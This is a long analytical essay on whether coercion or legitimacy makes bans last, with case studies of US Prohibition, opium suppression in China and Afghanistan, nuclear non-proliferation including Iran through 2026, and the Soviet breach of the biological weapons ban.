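A test in García-Jimeno's supplement to the published study suggests that when the bans reduced drinking, they did so by making alcohol harder to get, without making people want it less. Between 1911 and 1919, drunkenness arrests in cities that were already dry fell further when neighbouring states also went dry. A rise of 29 percentage points in the dry share of a state's border was associated with about 1.9 fewer arrests per 1,000 people, a tenth of the average. Drinkers in those cities had apparently been buying alcohol across the border. If the bans had worked by reducing people's desire to drink, the laws of neighbouring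 states should not have affected arrests.

### How enforcement turned opinion against the ban

In the published version of *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, García-Jimeno (2016) explains the collapse of support for Prohibition by separating people's moral views about alcohol from their beliefs about what a ban would do. Moral views change slowly, but beliefs about a ban's effects can change quickly. In 1920 those beliefs were very optimistic, even among many people with no strong objection to drinking.

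In the model, each city's voters choose how strictly to police alcohol. Strict policing drives out the more peaceful dealers and leaves the trade to those more willing to use violence, who cannot take their disputes to court. Murders rise, and residents who see this think less of the ban and choose weaker enforcement. Alcohol then becomes easier to buy. Eventually enough people turn against the ban to repeal it, even if their moral views about drinking have not changed.

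García-Jimeno fitted the model to records of policing, murders, drunkenness arrests and alcohol laws in American cities, and attributed a 15 percent increase in the murder rate to Prohibition enforcement. The results also suggest that the alcohol market recovered to 60 percent of its former size when cities relaxed their policing. The 60 percent figure is close to Miron and Zwiebel's estimate, but both studies rely partly on drunkenness arrests, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

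The draft also used the model to estimate what would have happened if people had been less optimistic at the start. Cities would have enforced the ban less, fewer people would have been murdered, and opinion would have turned against the ban more slowly. The keenest supporters may therefore have hastened repeal by insisting on strict enforcement. On this account, the ban lost its legitimacy because of crime rather than resentment of control.

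Other results in the supplement are less clear. A simpler comparison of 66 cities puts the rise in murders at about 2.4 per 100,000 people in the eighth year of prohibition, though the margin of error includes no rise. Police spending was still growing as a share of city budgets when drunkenness arrests began to rise again. Since police budgets cover every kind of crime, officers may have been fighting gangs while leaving drinkers alone, but smugglers and distillers may also have become better at their work.

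Opinion clearly turned against prohibition. Between referendums held before the ban began and those held after, the vote against it rose by about 10 percentage points in the South, 20 in the West and Midwest, and 30 in the Northeast. John D. Rockefeller, once a committed supporter, came to believe that drinking had increased and respect for the law had fallen. Democrats and Republicans in the House had voted 278 to 126 for the Eighteenth Amendment. Thirteen years after the ban took effect, they voted 288 to 121 to repeal it, and the states completed the repeal in December 1933.

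Some historians dispute that Prohibition failed. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues that it kept alcohol consumption down until long after repeal, that many people still wanted Prohibition back, and that repeal became possible mainly because of the Great Depression. The Depression may well explain the timing, since a legal alcohol industry promised jobs and taxes, but not why New York and other states stopped enforcing the ban during the prosperous 1920s. Still, the ban kept its legitimacy in places that had wanted it from the start. Six states stayed dry after national repeal, although most allowed beer.

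### Opium in China

China had a far larger drug market than the United States. *Change is Possible* (Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter, 2012) gives a historical estimate that people in China consumed more than 48,000 tons of opium in 1906, over twice the world's consumption of legal and illegal opiates a century later. Most users smoked only on festive occasions, but about 16 million were dependent. In 1906, the imperial government ordered farmers to phase out opium over nine years, closed opium dens and registered addicts, while Britain agreed to cut exports from India. Production and consumption fell substantially, which surprised almost everyone.

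The policy ended when the government lost control of the country. From about 1915, regional warlords encouraged opium use because they could tax it, and both the Nationalists and the Communists later profited from the trade. Harsh campaigns in the 1930s also failed to stop it. The authorities executed almost 2,000 drug offenders in 1935 and 1936 and crowded tens of thousands of smokers into prisons, where many died in epidemics. Meanwhile some users switched to heroin, which was stronger, had no smell and was easier to smuggle.

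The Communist government that took power in 1949 succeeded where these campaigns had failed. At the peak of its drive, in the second half of 1952, it arrested over 80,000 traffickers, imprisoned more than 30,000, many for life, and sentenced at least 880 to death. It forced users to give up the drug at home or in treatment centres, though it exempted some who were old or ill. Party workers held mass meetings to turn people against opium and gather reports about dealers. Paoli and colleagues credit the government with eliminating what was still by far the world's largest opium market.

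This success probably owed more to the state's greater reach than to severe punishment, since the known death sentences of 1952 were fewer than the executions of 1935 and 1936. The Communists controlled nearly the whole country, no rival army was living off opium taxes, and the party had members in villages and city neighbourhoods who could find out who was selling. Iran's government, by contrast, banned opium completely in 1955 but did not enforce the ban on consumption consistently. By 1968 the illegal market was so large that the government brought back legal production.

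Opium was also losing its appeal before 1949. Chinese elites had begun to consider smoking it old-fashioned and immoral in the 1930s, tobacco was replacing it, and penicillin could treat diseases that people had managed with opium. Similar changes elsewhere cut opium use without a ban. In Java, where the Dutch colonial government kept selling the drug, the share of people using it fell from about one in 20 in the 1880s to one in 600 in 1928. In Formosa (now Taiwan), the Japanese authorities sold opium only to registered smokers, whose number fell from 170,000 in 1900 to under 25,000 thirty years later.

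These declines took decades, whereas the Communist campaign took about three years. Changing attitudes can explain why opium use was falling, but not why it ended so abruptly. Without reliable yearly figures for the 1940s, nobody can say how much of the decline was due to arrests, how much to the party's persuasion and how much to opium already going out of fashion. These causes also reinforced one another, because neighbours are more willing to inform on dealers in a drug they despise.

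### The Taliban's two bans

The Taliban, the Islamist movement that has ruled Afghanistan twice, banned opium poppies in 2000 and again in 2022. UN estimates put cultivation at about 82,000 hectares in 2000, 8,000 in 2001 and 74,000 in 2002. Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) notes that the first ban collapsed a year after it began, following the American intervention. Most farmers had obeyed it for a single season, and cultivation returned to 90 percent of its old level as soon as the Taliban fell. That fits Hurd's description of a rule people obey out of fear, though one season is very little time for a new belief to take hold.

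In April 2022, eight months after returning to power, the Taliban outlawed all narcotics on religious grounds. Farmers had already planted that year's crop, so the ban's effect appeared in 2023.

| Harvest | Opium poppy (hectares) | Opium produced (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 |
| 2023 | about 10,800 | about 330 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | about 430 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 |
| 2026 | 43,300 | just under 1,500 |

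The figures come from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which relies largely on satellite images. The UN Information Service (2024) said the ban had "virtually eliminated" poppy in much of the country in 2023. UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) reports that most farmers were still obeying the ban in its third year of enforcement, although drought also reduced the 2025 harvest.

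Afghan farmers gave up a lot of income by obeying the opium ban. *Afghanistan opium poppy cultivation surges despite gov't ban* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that in 2023 a hectare of poppy brought in about $10,000 and a hectare of wheat just over $770. Scarcity also raised the price of opium from under $100 a kilogram before the ban to $570 in 2025, so breaking the ban became more profitable as the ban reduced supply. The threat of punishment and the ban's religious authority must together have been very strong to keep 95 percent of the land clear of poppy despite that incentive.

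The effects of coercion and legitimacy are hard to separate. Before 2022 farmers grew most poppy in the southwest, where the Taliban has long had much of its support. By 2026 about three-quarters of cultivation was in the northeast. Religious and political loyalty could explain this pattern, but so could terrain, since the main producing province, Badakhshan, is very mountainous and therefore harder to police. Self-interest may also have encouraged compliance, because anyone who still held opium from earlier harvests could sell it for several times its old price. KabulNow (2026) reports a UNODC estimate that these stocks might last until the end of 2026.

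Farmers without savings or stored opium had much less reason to accept the ban. In northern provinces, 85 percent of families could not replace their poppy income, according to Euronews' *Afghan farmers suffer heavy losses after Taliban ban opium poppy cultivation* (2025). The BBC's *Afghan opium crop plummets after Taliban ban* (2025) reports that over 40 percent of available farmland lay fallow for lack of profitable crops, water or suitable weather. UN News' *تقرير أممي* (2025) adds that nearly four million Afghans had returned from neighbouring countries and were competing for scarce work while foreign aid shrank. The price of cotton, one of the legal alternatives, fell by about two-thirds, which farmers blamed on Pakistan's closure of the border.

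The area of Afghan land under poppy quadrupled between the 2025 harvest and the next. In 2025 UNODC still thought that the crop's near-disappearance from its old strongholds illustrated the "scale and durability" of the Taliban's ban. *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (Global Issues, 2026) says growers avoided detection by hiding small plots in cereal fields or walled compounds and by staggering their planting and harvesting. *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026) reports that farmers blame debt, failed crops and the lack of alternatives for their decision to grow poppy. Yield per hectare rose by only about a sixth, so better rain accounted for only a small part of the extra opium.

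The government was still enforcing the ban and reported destroying 22,000 hectares of poppy in 2026, a figure UNODC could not verify. ABC Color's *Afganistán multiplica por cinco la producción de opio pese al veto* (2026) reports that several people died in protests against the eradication in Badakhshan in May and June. The Taliban says UNODC's estimate of the area under poppy was about double the true figure because the agency failed to subtract destroyed fields, but UNODC says it had already subtracted them. Even on UNODC's figures, cultivation remained below a fifth of its pre-ban level, and ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it was too early to tell whether the increase would last.

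According to NDTV Profit's *'Without Opium, We Cannot Afford Food'* (2026), the Taliban has acknowledged that its opium ban cannot last unless farmers have other ways to earn a living. UNODC estimated in 2025 that providing these livelihoods would cost about $500 million, of which donors and the Taliban had supplied a tenth.

Some production also moved abroad. Myanmar overtook Afghanistan as the largest grower, with 53,000 hectares in 2025, and UN News (2025) reports signs that its heroin was reaching markets Afghanistan used to supply. Civil war and poverty in Myanmar contributed to the shift. But Myanmar's poppy fields covered less than a quarter of the area Afghanistan's had before the ban, so world supply fell, and by 2026 there were early signs of a heroin shortage in Europe. Meanwhile, traffickers around Afghanistan were turning to methamphetamine, which is easier to make than opium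 and harder to detect.

### Quick results that proved hard to keep

Coercion worked quickly in all these cases. Drinking in America fell by perhaps two-thirds at the start of Prohibition, and the Taliban twice removed at least 90 percent of Afghan poppy within about a year. Where opium use declined because people lost interest in it, as in Java, a comparable fall took about forty years.

These reductions were harder to sustain. American drinking recovered while Prohibition was still in force, and Afghan opium cultivation quadrupled under the same government and religious decree. China's suppression lasted longest, but so did the close control of daily life that made it possible. Illegal drug use returned there in the 1980s, after the government loosened its control of travel and trade. None of these bans clearly shows that forcing people to stop led them to keep abstaining after enforcement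 ended. The closest case is America, where drinking was lower after repeal, but the Depression could also explain that.

Under Prohibition, Americans suffered murders, clogged courts and a loss of respect for the law, but as voters they could end the policy. Chinese prisoners and Afghan farmers suffered much more under opium bans and had no such power. This may be why democracies find it harder to keep up coercion against a product that many people want. It also means that a ban's survival under a dictatorship is weak evidence that people accept it.

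Prohibition had the strongest democratic mandate of these bans but lost its support within thirteen years, while the Taliban, an unelected government that no foreign state then recognised, cleared nearly all of Afghanistan's poppy fields in one season. Anyone who thinks lasting bans depend on legitimacy has to explain this contrast. One answer is that winning a vote does not make a rule legitimate to the people it restrains. American drinkers and their city officials had never accepted Prohibition, whereas many Afghans may have considered opium sinful. That is plausible, but it is easy to use legitimacy to explain a result after the fact. Afghan farmers' religious beliefs probably changed little between 2025 and 2026, yet the area they planted with poppy quadrupled.

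The evidence also counts against the view that coercion makes bans work. Opium use in Java and Formosa collapsed while governments were still selling it. American enforcement of Prohibition failed largely because sheriffs, juries and state legislatures declined to carry it out, much as Hume would have predicted. China's earlier rulers were willing to execute people, but they could not suppress opium while other armed groups profited from it.

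## What has kept most states from building nuclear weapons?

Most governments have obeyed the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons for over fifty years. The ban has to restrain fewer than 200 governments, whereas the bans on alcohol and opium had to restrain millions of drinkers, farmers and dealers.

Its legal basis is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The five members that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must pursue disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire any, and in return have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. They must also accept safeguards, which are checks by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)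 inspectors that nuclear material meant for peaceful use does not end up in weapons. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Besides those five, they are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving. American officials once expected many more. In a May 1957 memorandum quoted by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) in *Roundtable XI-9*, the CIA predicted that France would start making weapons within a year or so and Sweden around 1961. The agency considered West Germany almost certain to follow France, expected China and probably Japan to seek the bomb within a decade, and thought Israel might eventually get the material for one. A 1958 intelligence estimate added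 that if France and West Germany went ahead, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands would feel strong pressure to join them. Of the nine countries named in these two forecasts, only France, China and Israel built the bomb.

Governments have also become less interested in building nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the next three decades or so.

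### Sanctions that deter before anyone imposes them

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller credits American coercion with much of this decline. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that committed the United States to punish states for taking certain steps towards the bomb, mainly by cutting off economic and military support. This gave governments that relied heavily on the United States a strong reason not to start a weapons program. The states that started one anyway were mostly isolated regimes with little American support to lose.

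This would explain why sanctions look so ineffective once the United States imposes them. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Miller's later book, they succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases in which a programme was already under way, and failed in South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, among others. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, who reviewed the book for the roundtable, compared judging sanctions by these cases to judging a speed limit by the tickets police write, without counting the drivers who slow down to avoid one.

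Suppose twenty governments want nuclear weapons. The threat of US sanctions dissuades sixteen, and the other four are too determined for sanctions to stop. The United States then imposes sanctions on those four and fails every time, although its threat has stopped 80 percent of the programmes.

Such an argument can count any state without a bomb as a success, so Miller tested a more specific prediction on worldwide data from 1950 to 2000. If the threat of sanctions made the difference, dependence on American trade, aid and troops should have discouraged nuclear programmes more after the threat became credible in the late 1970s than before. He found that it did, even after he accounted for NPT membership.

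South Korea and Taiwan help to show how the threat of punishment works. Both started programmes before Congress passed the laws, when they had less reason to expect punishment, and both gave in to American pressure. A government that starts a programme after the laws passed has usually already decided that it can withstand the punishment.

But other things changed at about the same time. The main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s to restrict sales, which made the bomb harder to build whether or not a government feared sanctions. Fuhrmann suspected that the difference Miller found between the periods before and after 1976 might partly reflect the effects of the NPT. Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, thought Miller neglected the Soviet Union. In Coe's view, each superpower realised that if it let its allies have the bomb, the other would do the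 same. Both would lose influence over their allies without gaining much advantage, so they cooperated to stop any more states from getting the bomb. American sanctions may therefore have worked partly because a state that lost American support couldn't get a bomb from Moscow instead.

Dependence on the United States is also an ambiguous measure. A country with American troops on its soil has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington, but it also has less need for nuclear weapons of its own. Miller says dependent states are probably also more sensitive to norms the United States promotes. His results are good evidence that relations with the United States mattered, but weaker evidence that they mattered only because states feared losing them.

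The United States has also not always carried out its threat. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it needed Pakistan's help, so it made stopping Pakistan's nuclear programme a lower priority. The threat still seems to have deterred America's partners. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the United States has not had to sanction a partner's government for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998.

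### Attacks on nuclear facilities

Some governments have used bombs or sabotage instead of sanctions. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either when the two had already fought each other, when the state with the programme was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. The risk of retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter attackers. Other researchers later got the same main estimate from the original data and code, which makes a computing error unlikely but doesn't show whether the data are accurate.

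Some cases suggest that condemnation does matter. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that India dropped plans to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because officials feared international condemnation. In 2007 President George W. Bush declined an Israeli request to bomb a reactor in Syria because he expected "severe blowback". Israel then bombed it, and few leaders objected. The statistical study may miss such restraint because it groups attacks with plans that governments considered but abandoned.

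*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Attacks during wars did less, because they often missed or because the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The successful strikes came long before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least justification. A government that waits until the danger is obvious can justify an attack more easily, but the attack is less likely to succeed.

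Bombing can explain very little of why most states have not built nuclear weapons. When Fuhrmann wrote, every state that had suffered such an attack before it had nuclear weapons was a non-democracy, although many democracies had considered building them. Fear of an air raid does not plausibly explain why Sweden or Japan has no nuclear weapons.

### Iraq after the strike on Osirak

Iraq is the best-known case in which force may have made a government more determined to build nuclear weapons. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied and the IAEA was monitoring. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them.

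Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used evidence that emerged after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, including interviews with scientists from the nuclear programme. She found that before the attack on Osirak, Iraq's pursuit of a weapons capability was "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). Iraq wanted the reactor to gain experience, not to make plutonium for bombs. That experience would have been useful if Iraq later acquired a larger reactor without inspections.

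After the attack, Saddam secretly set up a formal weapons programme. It had to use a slower and more difficult method and wasted a lot of effort, but Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack had mixed effects, the most important being that it transformed and intensified Iraq's efforts.

Braut-Hegghammer's evidence about what Iraqi scientists were doing before and after 1981 is strong. It is less clear what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone, since he was already at war with Iran and might have ordered a serious programme anyway. According to *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011), she also warned against using Iraq to predict what would happen elsewhere. Syria, for example, cleared away the remains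 of its reactor after the 2007 raid.

A single air raid made things worse in Iraq, but the country later lost a war and faced years of sanctions and intrusive inspections. This far more extensive coercion left Iraq without a bomb, so the case doesn't show that coercion as a whole failed there.

In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggested that the effect of a strike depends on how far a programme has progressed. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding would cost too much, but one that can already produce its own bomb material has the knowledge to rebuild quickly, and officials and scientists with a stake in doing so. She gave Iran as an example of the second kind. It could make the material, but its leaders had not agreed to build a weapon, and she thought an attack might lead them to do so.

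### Protection, norms and a fair bargain

A state that trusts an ally to defend it has less need for its own bomb. The United States has promised to defend many of its allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Bell (2023) credits it with "coercing or persuading" West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their programmes. In an alliance it can be hard to tell coercion from persuasion, because an offer of protection also implies a threat to withdraw it.

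If protection matters, doubts about it should revive interest in the bomb, and there are signs that they have. The Carnegie Endowment described active discussion of nuclear weapons in South Korea in 2023. Mukhatzhanova (2026), in *War in the Middle East*, says that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and worries about American promises have led politicians in several regions to wonder whether a bomb is the best guarantee of safety. But discussing a bomb is still far from building one, and South Korea would have to break or leave the NPT to do it.

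The effect of norms is harder to isolate, partly because governments with secret nuclear programmes have every reason to deny having them. One role of the NPT may be to make coercion more acceptable. Fuhrmann pointed out that because the treaty sets out what states may not do, punishing a violator is easier to justify and many countries can more easily be brought to join in. Miller thinks that in at least two cases, broad sanctions of this kind made a government back down because they cost it more than it had expected. So even sanctions may work better when other governments regard the rule as legitimate.

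The unequal terms of the NPT are its most obvious weakness. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, said in May 2026 that nuclear-armed states were wrong to assume others would keep their promises if they did not pursue disarmament themselves. Enforcement has been uneven too. Bell notes that the United States made deals to keep the arsenals of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan out of public view instead of insisting that they disarm.

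Yet the treaty has lasted for more than half a century on these terms, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. If fairness decided whether states complied, more should have left by now. Self-interest is one likely reason they haven't. A country that gives up the bomb benefits mainly because its neighbours do too, and it would lose that benefit by leaving, however many warheads Russia or the United States keeps. This resembles Levi's quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people accept a burden as long as others share it. If so, a neighbour's violation would threaten the treaty more than slow disarmament by the nuclear powers does.

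### Why the taboo on use is a separate matter

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The taboo that Tannenwald describes is against *using* nuclear weapons, and it has lasted among states that own thousands of them. It restrains the nine governments that have the bomb, while a ban on acquiring the bomb mainly restrains governments that don't have it.

A strong taboo on using nuclear weapons could reduce demand for them, since a weapon that nobody dares to use is worth less. But the taboo could also increase demand. South Korea and Japan rely on the American threat to use nuclear weapons in their defence. If they became convinced that no American president would ever do so, they would have more reason to want their own. We therefore cannot treat the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 as evidence that the NPT has worked, or a new nuclear state as proof that the taboo has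 failed.

### Iran from the 2015 deal to the war of 2026

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970 and denies wanting a bomb. In 2015 it agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although Iran was complying. The following year Iran began to expand its programme.

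According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, by early 2025 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within days and for up to ten within weeks. Turning the uranium into a crude device would have taken months more. American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iran's main enrichment plants, but since 2021 they had been unable to visit the workshops that made the centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

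On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations by failing to answer questions about undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, two days before Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet. On 22 June the United States attacked three nuclear sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". The first American intelligence report estimated that the programme had been delayed by a few months, and a later one estimated one to two years. The director of national intelligence said rebuilding the three sites would take years.

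Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran later let inspectors into sites that the bombing had not damaged. In September the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo on inspecting the rest, but according to the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, Iran declared it void two months later.

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel again went to war with Iran while negotiations were under way. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump cited Iran's nuclear ambitions as a reason, but Mukhatzhanova notes that few of the targets were nuclear sites and that Iran had shown no sign of significantly rebuilding its capabilities. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material since June* (2026) reports that the two sides were still exchanging attacks in mid-November.

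Some Iranian politicians now want to leave the NPT. A member of parliament introduced a bill to do so on 28 March (Flatoff, 2026, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*). Pressure grew in September, when the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, which *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* (Al-Ahed News) describes as the board's first such step against Iran in two decades. Lawmakers then submitted another urgent bill. In late November, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the head of parliament's national security committee had promised to pass a withdrawal law quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave. The leaders had not yet made that decision.

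| | Before the strikes of June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main enrichment plants | Working, with regular inspections | Badly damaged, with no inspections |
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent (weapons-grade is about 90) | Over 440 kg, which the IAEA could check | Location and condition unknown |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared the day before the strikes | Never inspected, exact location unconfirmed |
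| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Open to inspectors | The only declared site about which Iran gives the IAEA information |

The 440 kg of uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites* (Weiss, 2026) cites a Reuters report that satellites have detected vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran kept such material. Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

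### Did force stop Iran or remove the inspectors?

Supporters of the strikes can point to what Iran lost. The IAEA judged that the strikes had destroyed the smaller of two enrichment plants at Natanz and had probably wrecked the centrifuges at Fordow, where Iran made most of its 60 percent uranium. Iran also lost the plant it would have used to turn uranium into metal for a bomb, and Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. In October 2026, nearly a year and a half after the first strikes, Iran had no known bomb. That month, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

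Fear of another attack may also help keep Iran in the NPT. Analysts told DW in *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) that the three months' notice required for withdrawal would give Israel and the United States time to respond, and that both countries might take withdrawal as a sign that Iran was building a bomb. The analysts thought Iran gained more by threatening to leave while restricting inspections than it would by leaving.

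Critics of the strikes reply that the attackers destroyed buildings but lost track of the most dangerous material. Before June 2025, inspectors would have noticed if Iran had started making weapons-grade uranium at its declared plants. Now Iran might be able to make it at a small hidden plant, using some surviving centrifuges and part of the stockpile. Foreign spies can make up for some of the lost monitoring, and the accuracy of the 2025 strikes suggests that Israel had very good ones. But spies have to discover a secret site rather than count the uranium at a known one, as inspectors could.

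Iran also has less reason to let inspectors back in. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* quotes a September 2026 statement, signed by 130 members of parliament, saying that accepting inspections "has brought not the slightest security for the Iranian nation" and had helped enemies choose their targets. Iran has offered no evidence that the IAEA took part in the attacks. But even a government that doesn't think inspectors are spies could see a risk in telling them where its uranium is while the country is being bombed.

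The dispute exposes an assumption in the deterrence formula, which is that only violators suffer the penalty. Suppose that a state which breaks the ban is punished with probability v, and a state which keeps it is punished anyway with probability c. The state will then break the ban if

B > (v − c)F + m.

Say the gain from breaking the ban (B) is 100, the penalty (F) is 1,000 and the state has no reluctance that comes from believing in the rule (m = 0). A 50 percent chance of punishment then easily deters a state that expects to be safe if it complies. But if the state thinks it has a 45 percent chance of being attacked even if it complies, breaking the ban adds only 50 to its expected penalty. That is less than the gain, so the threat no longer deters it, even though the attacker is no weaker. B may also rise if leaders decide that only a bomb would prevent the next attack.

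Coe similarly argues that American inducements failed to stop France and Pakistan because both expected the benefits whether or not they gave up their programmes. Miller (2019) also wants states that make a nuclear bargain to receive prompt and meaningful relief from sanctions.

How well this describes Iran depends on whether it was complying. Iran was complying with the 2015 deal when the United States left, which supports the critics. By June 2025, it had been enriching uranium far beyond ordinary civilian needs for years, and the IAEA had just found it in breach of its obligations. But the first strikes came a day after that finding, so Iran had no time to correct the breach.

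Both sides may be right about different periods. The strikes have probably delayed an Iranian bomb, as Kreps and Fuhrmann's research would suggest. The full effect of the Osirak attack on Iraq took about ten years to emerge, so it is too early to say whether Iran will follow the same path. A delay of a year or two does little for a ban meant to last generations unless the attackers can repeat it. To do that, they would need to know where the targets are, and they have less information now than in June 2025.

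### The 2026 Review Conference

Members of the NPT normally meet every five years to review it. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026, the third in a row without an agreed final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

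The bargain over disarmament was also in trouble. The five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals or rely on them less. The final draft dropped the first version's language on the urgency of disarmament and its criticism of states that were expanding their arsenals. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to both this resistance and the Iran war. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

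The failure had no direct legal effect, because members' obligations do not depend on a final document. It is also poor evidence that states without the bomb are losing confidence in the ban. The final dispute was between the United States and Iran. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022, and the United States in 2015. A group of six non-nuclear states, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, complained afterwards that the nuclear powers had been inflexible, but did not threaten to leave. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, found that governments still strongly supported the treaty in words but had done too little to carry it out. The next review conference is due in 2031. South Korea and other states that could build a bomb will probably pay more attention to what Iran does before then than to any document the conference produces.

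## Have bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines held?

The NPT lets five members keep nuclear weapons, but the treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines apply equally to every country that joins. Those three treaties differ in how much checking and punishment they provide for. Any comparison between them is rough because the weapons differ too.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Ottawa treaty on landmines |
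|---|---|---|---|
| Took effect | 1975 | 1997 | 1999 |
| Who checks compliance | No inspectorate; members send in reports about themselves | A permanent inspectorate | Members report on themselves |
| Main penalty | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Loss of voting rights, referral to the UN | None |
| Best-known failure | Secret Soviet programme | Syria's gas attacks | Five members left in 2025–26 |

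### The Soviet programme that grew under the ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, forbids members to make or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. An earlier British draft also banned research and provided for verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when negotiating the final text.

The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and it destroyed its stocks in front of journalists. At about the same time the Soviet Union, which had run a programme since about 1928, began a much larger one that used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. Its hub was Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, writes in *Biohazard* that the network covered more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

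Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision partly to scientists' ambitions. Soviet biology lagged behind the West's. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, apparently promoted genetic engineering as a source of weapons because that was the surest way to fund it. He supposedly said the Party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

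Distrust of the United States also helped supporters of the Soviet programme. Security officers told scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. American agents had planted false reports of a secret American programme until 1971, although no known Politburo document mentions these reports. Levi's account of quasi-voluntary compliance would predict problems with compliance when rivals cannot check on each other. But Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew that the American programme had ended, so better proof of American compliance might not have changed the Soviet decision.

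Biopreparat used layered cover stories. Its institutes did some real civilian work, which was all that outsiders heard about. It told many employees that the secret work was defensive, which the convention allows. At Vector, a virus institute, only about 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was offensive. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, learned that the work broke a treaty only after defecting, according to The Spectator (1993). *Pravda* had reported that the convention was in force but had not printed the articles that said what it banned.

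People who built illegal weapons have a reason to plead ignorance, and one of Pasechnik's colleagues scoffed that anyone could have guessed what the work was for. But if their accounts are even partly true, some of the people best placed to expose the programme did not know what the ban said, so belief in it could not restrain them.

### How the secret came out

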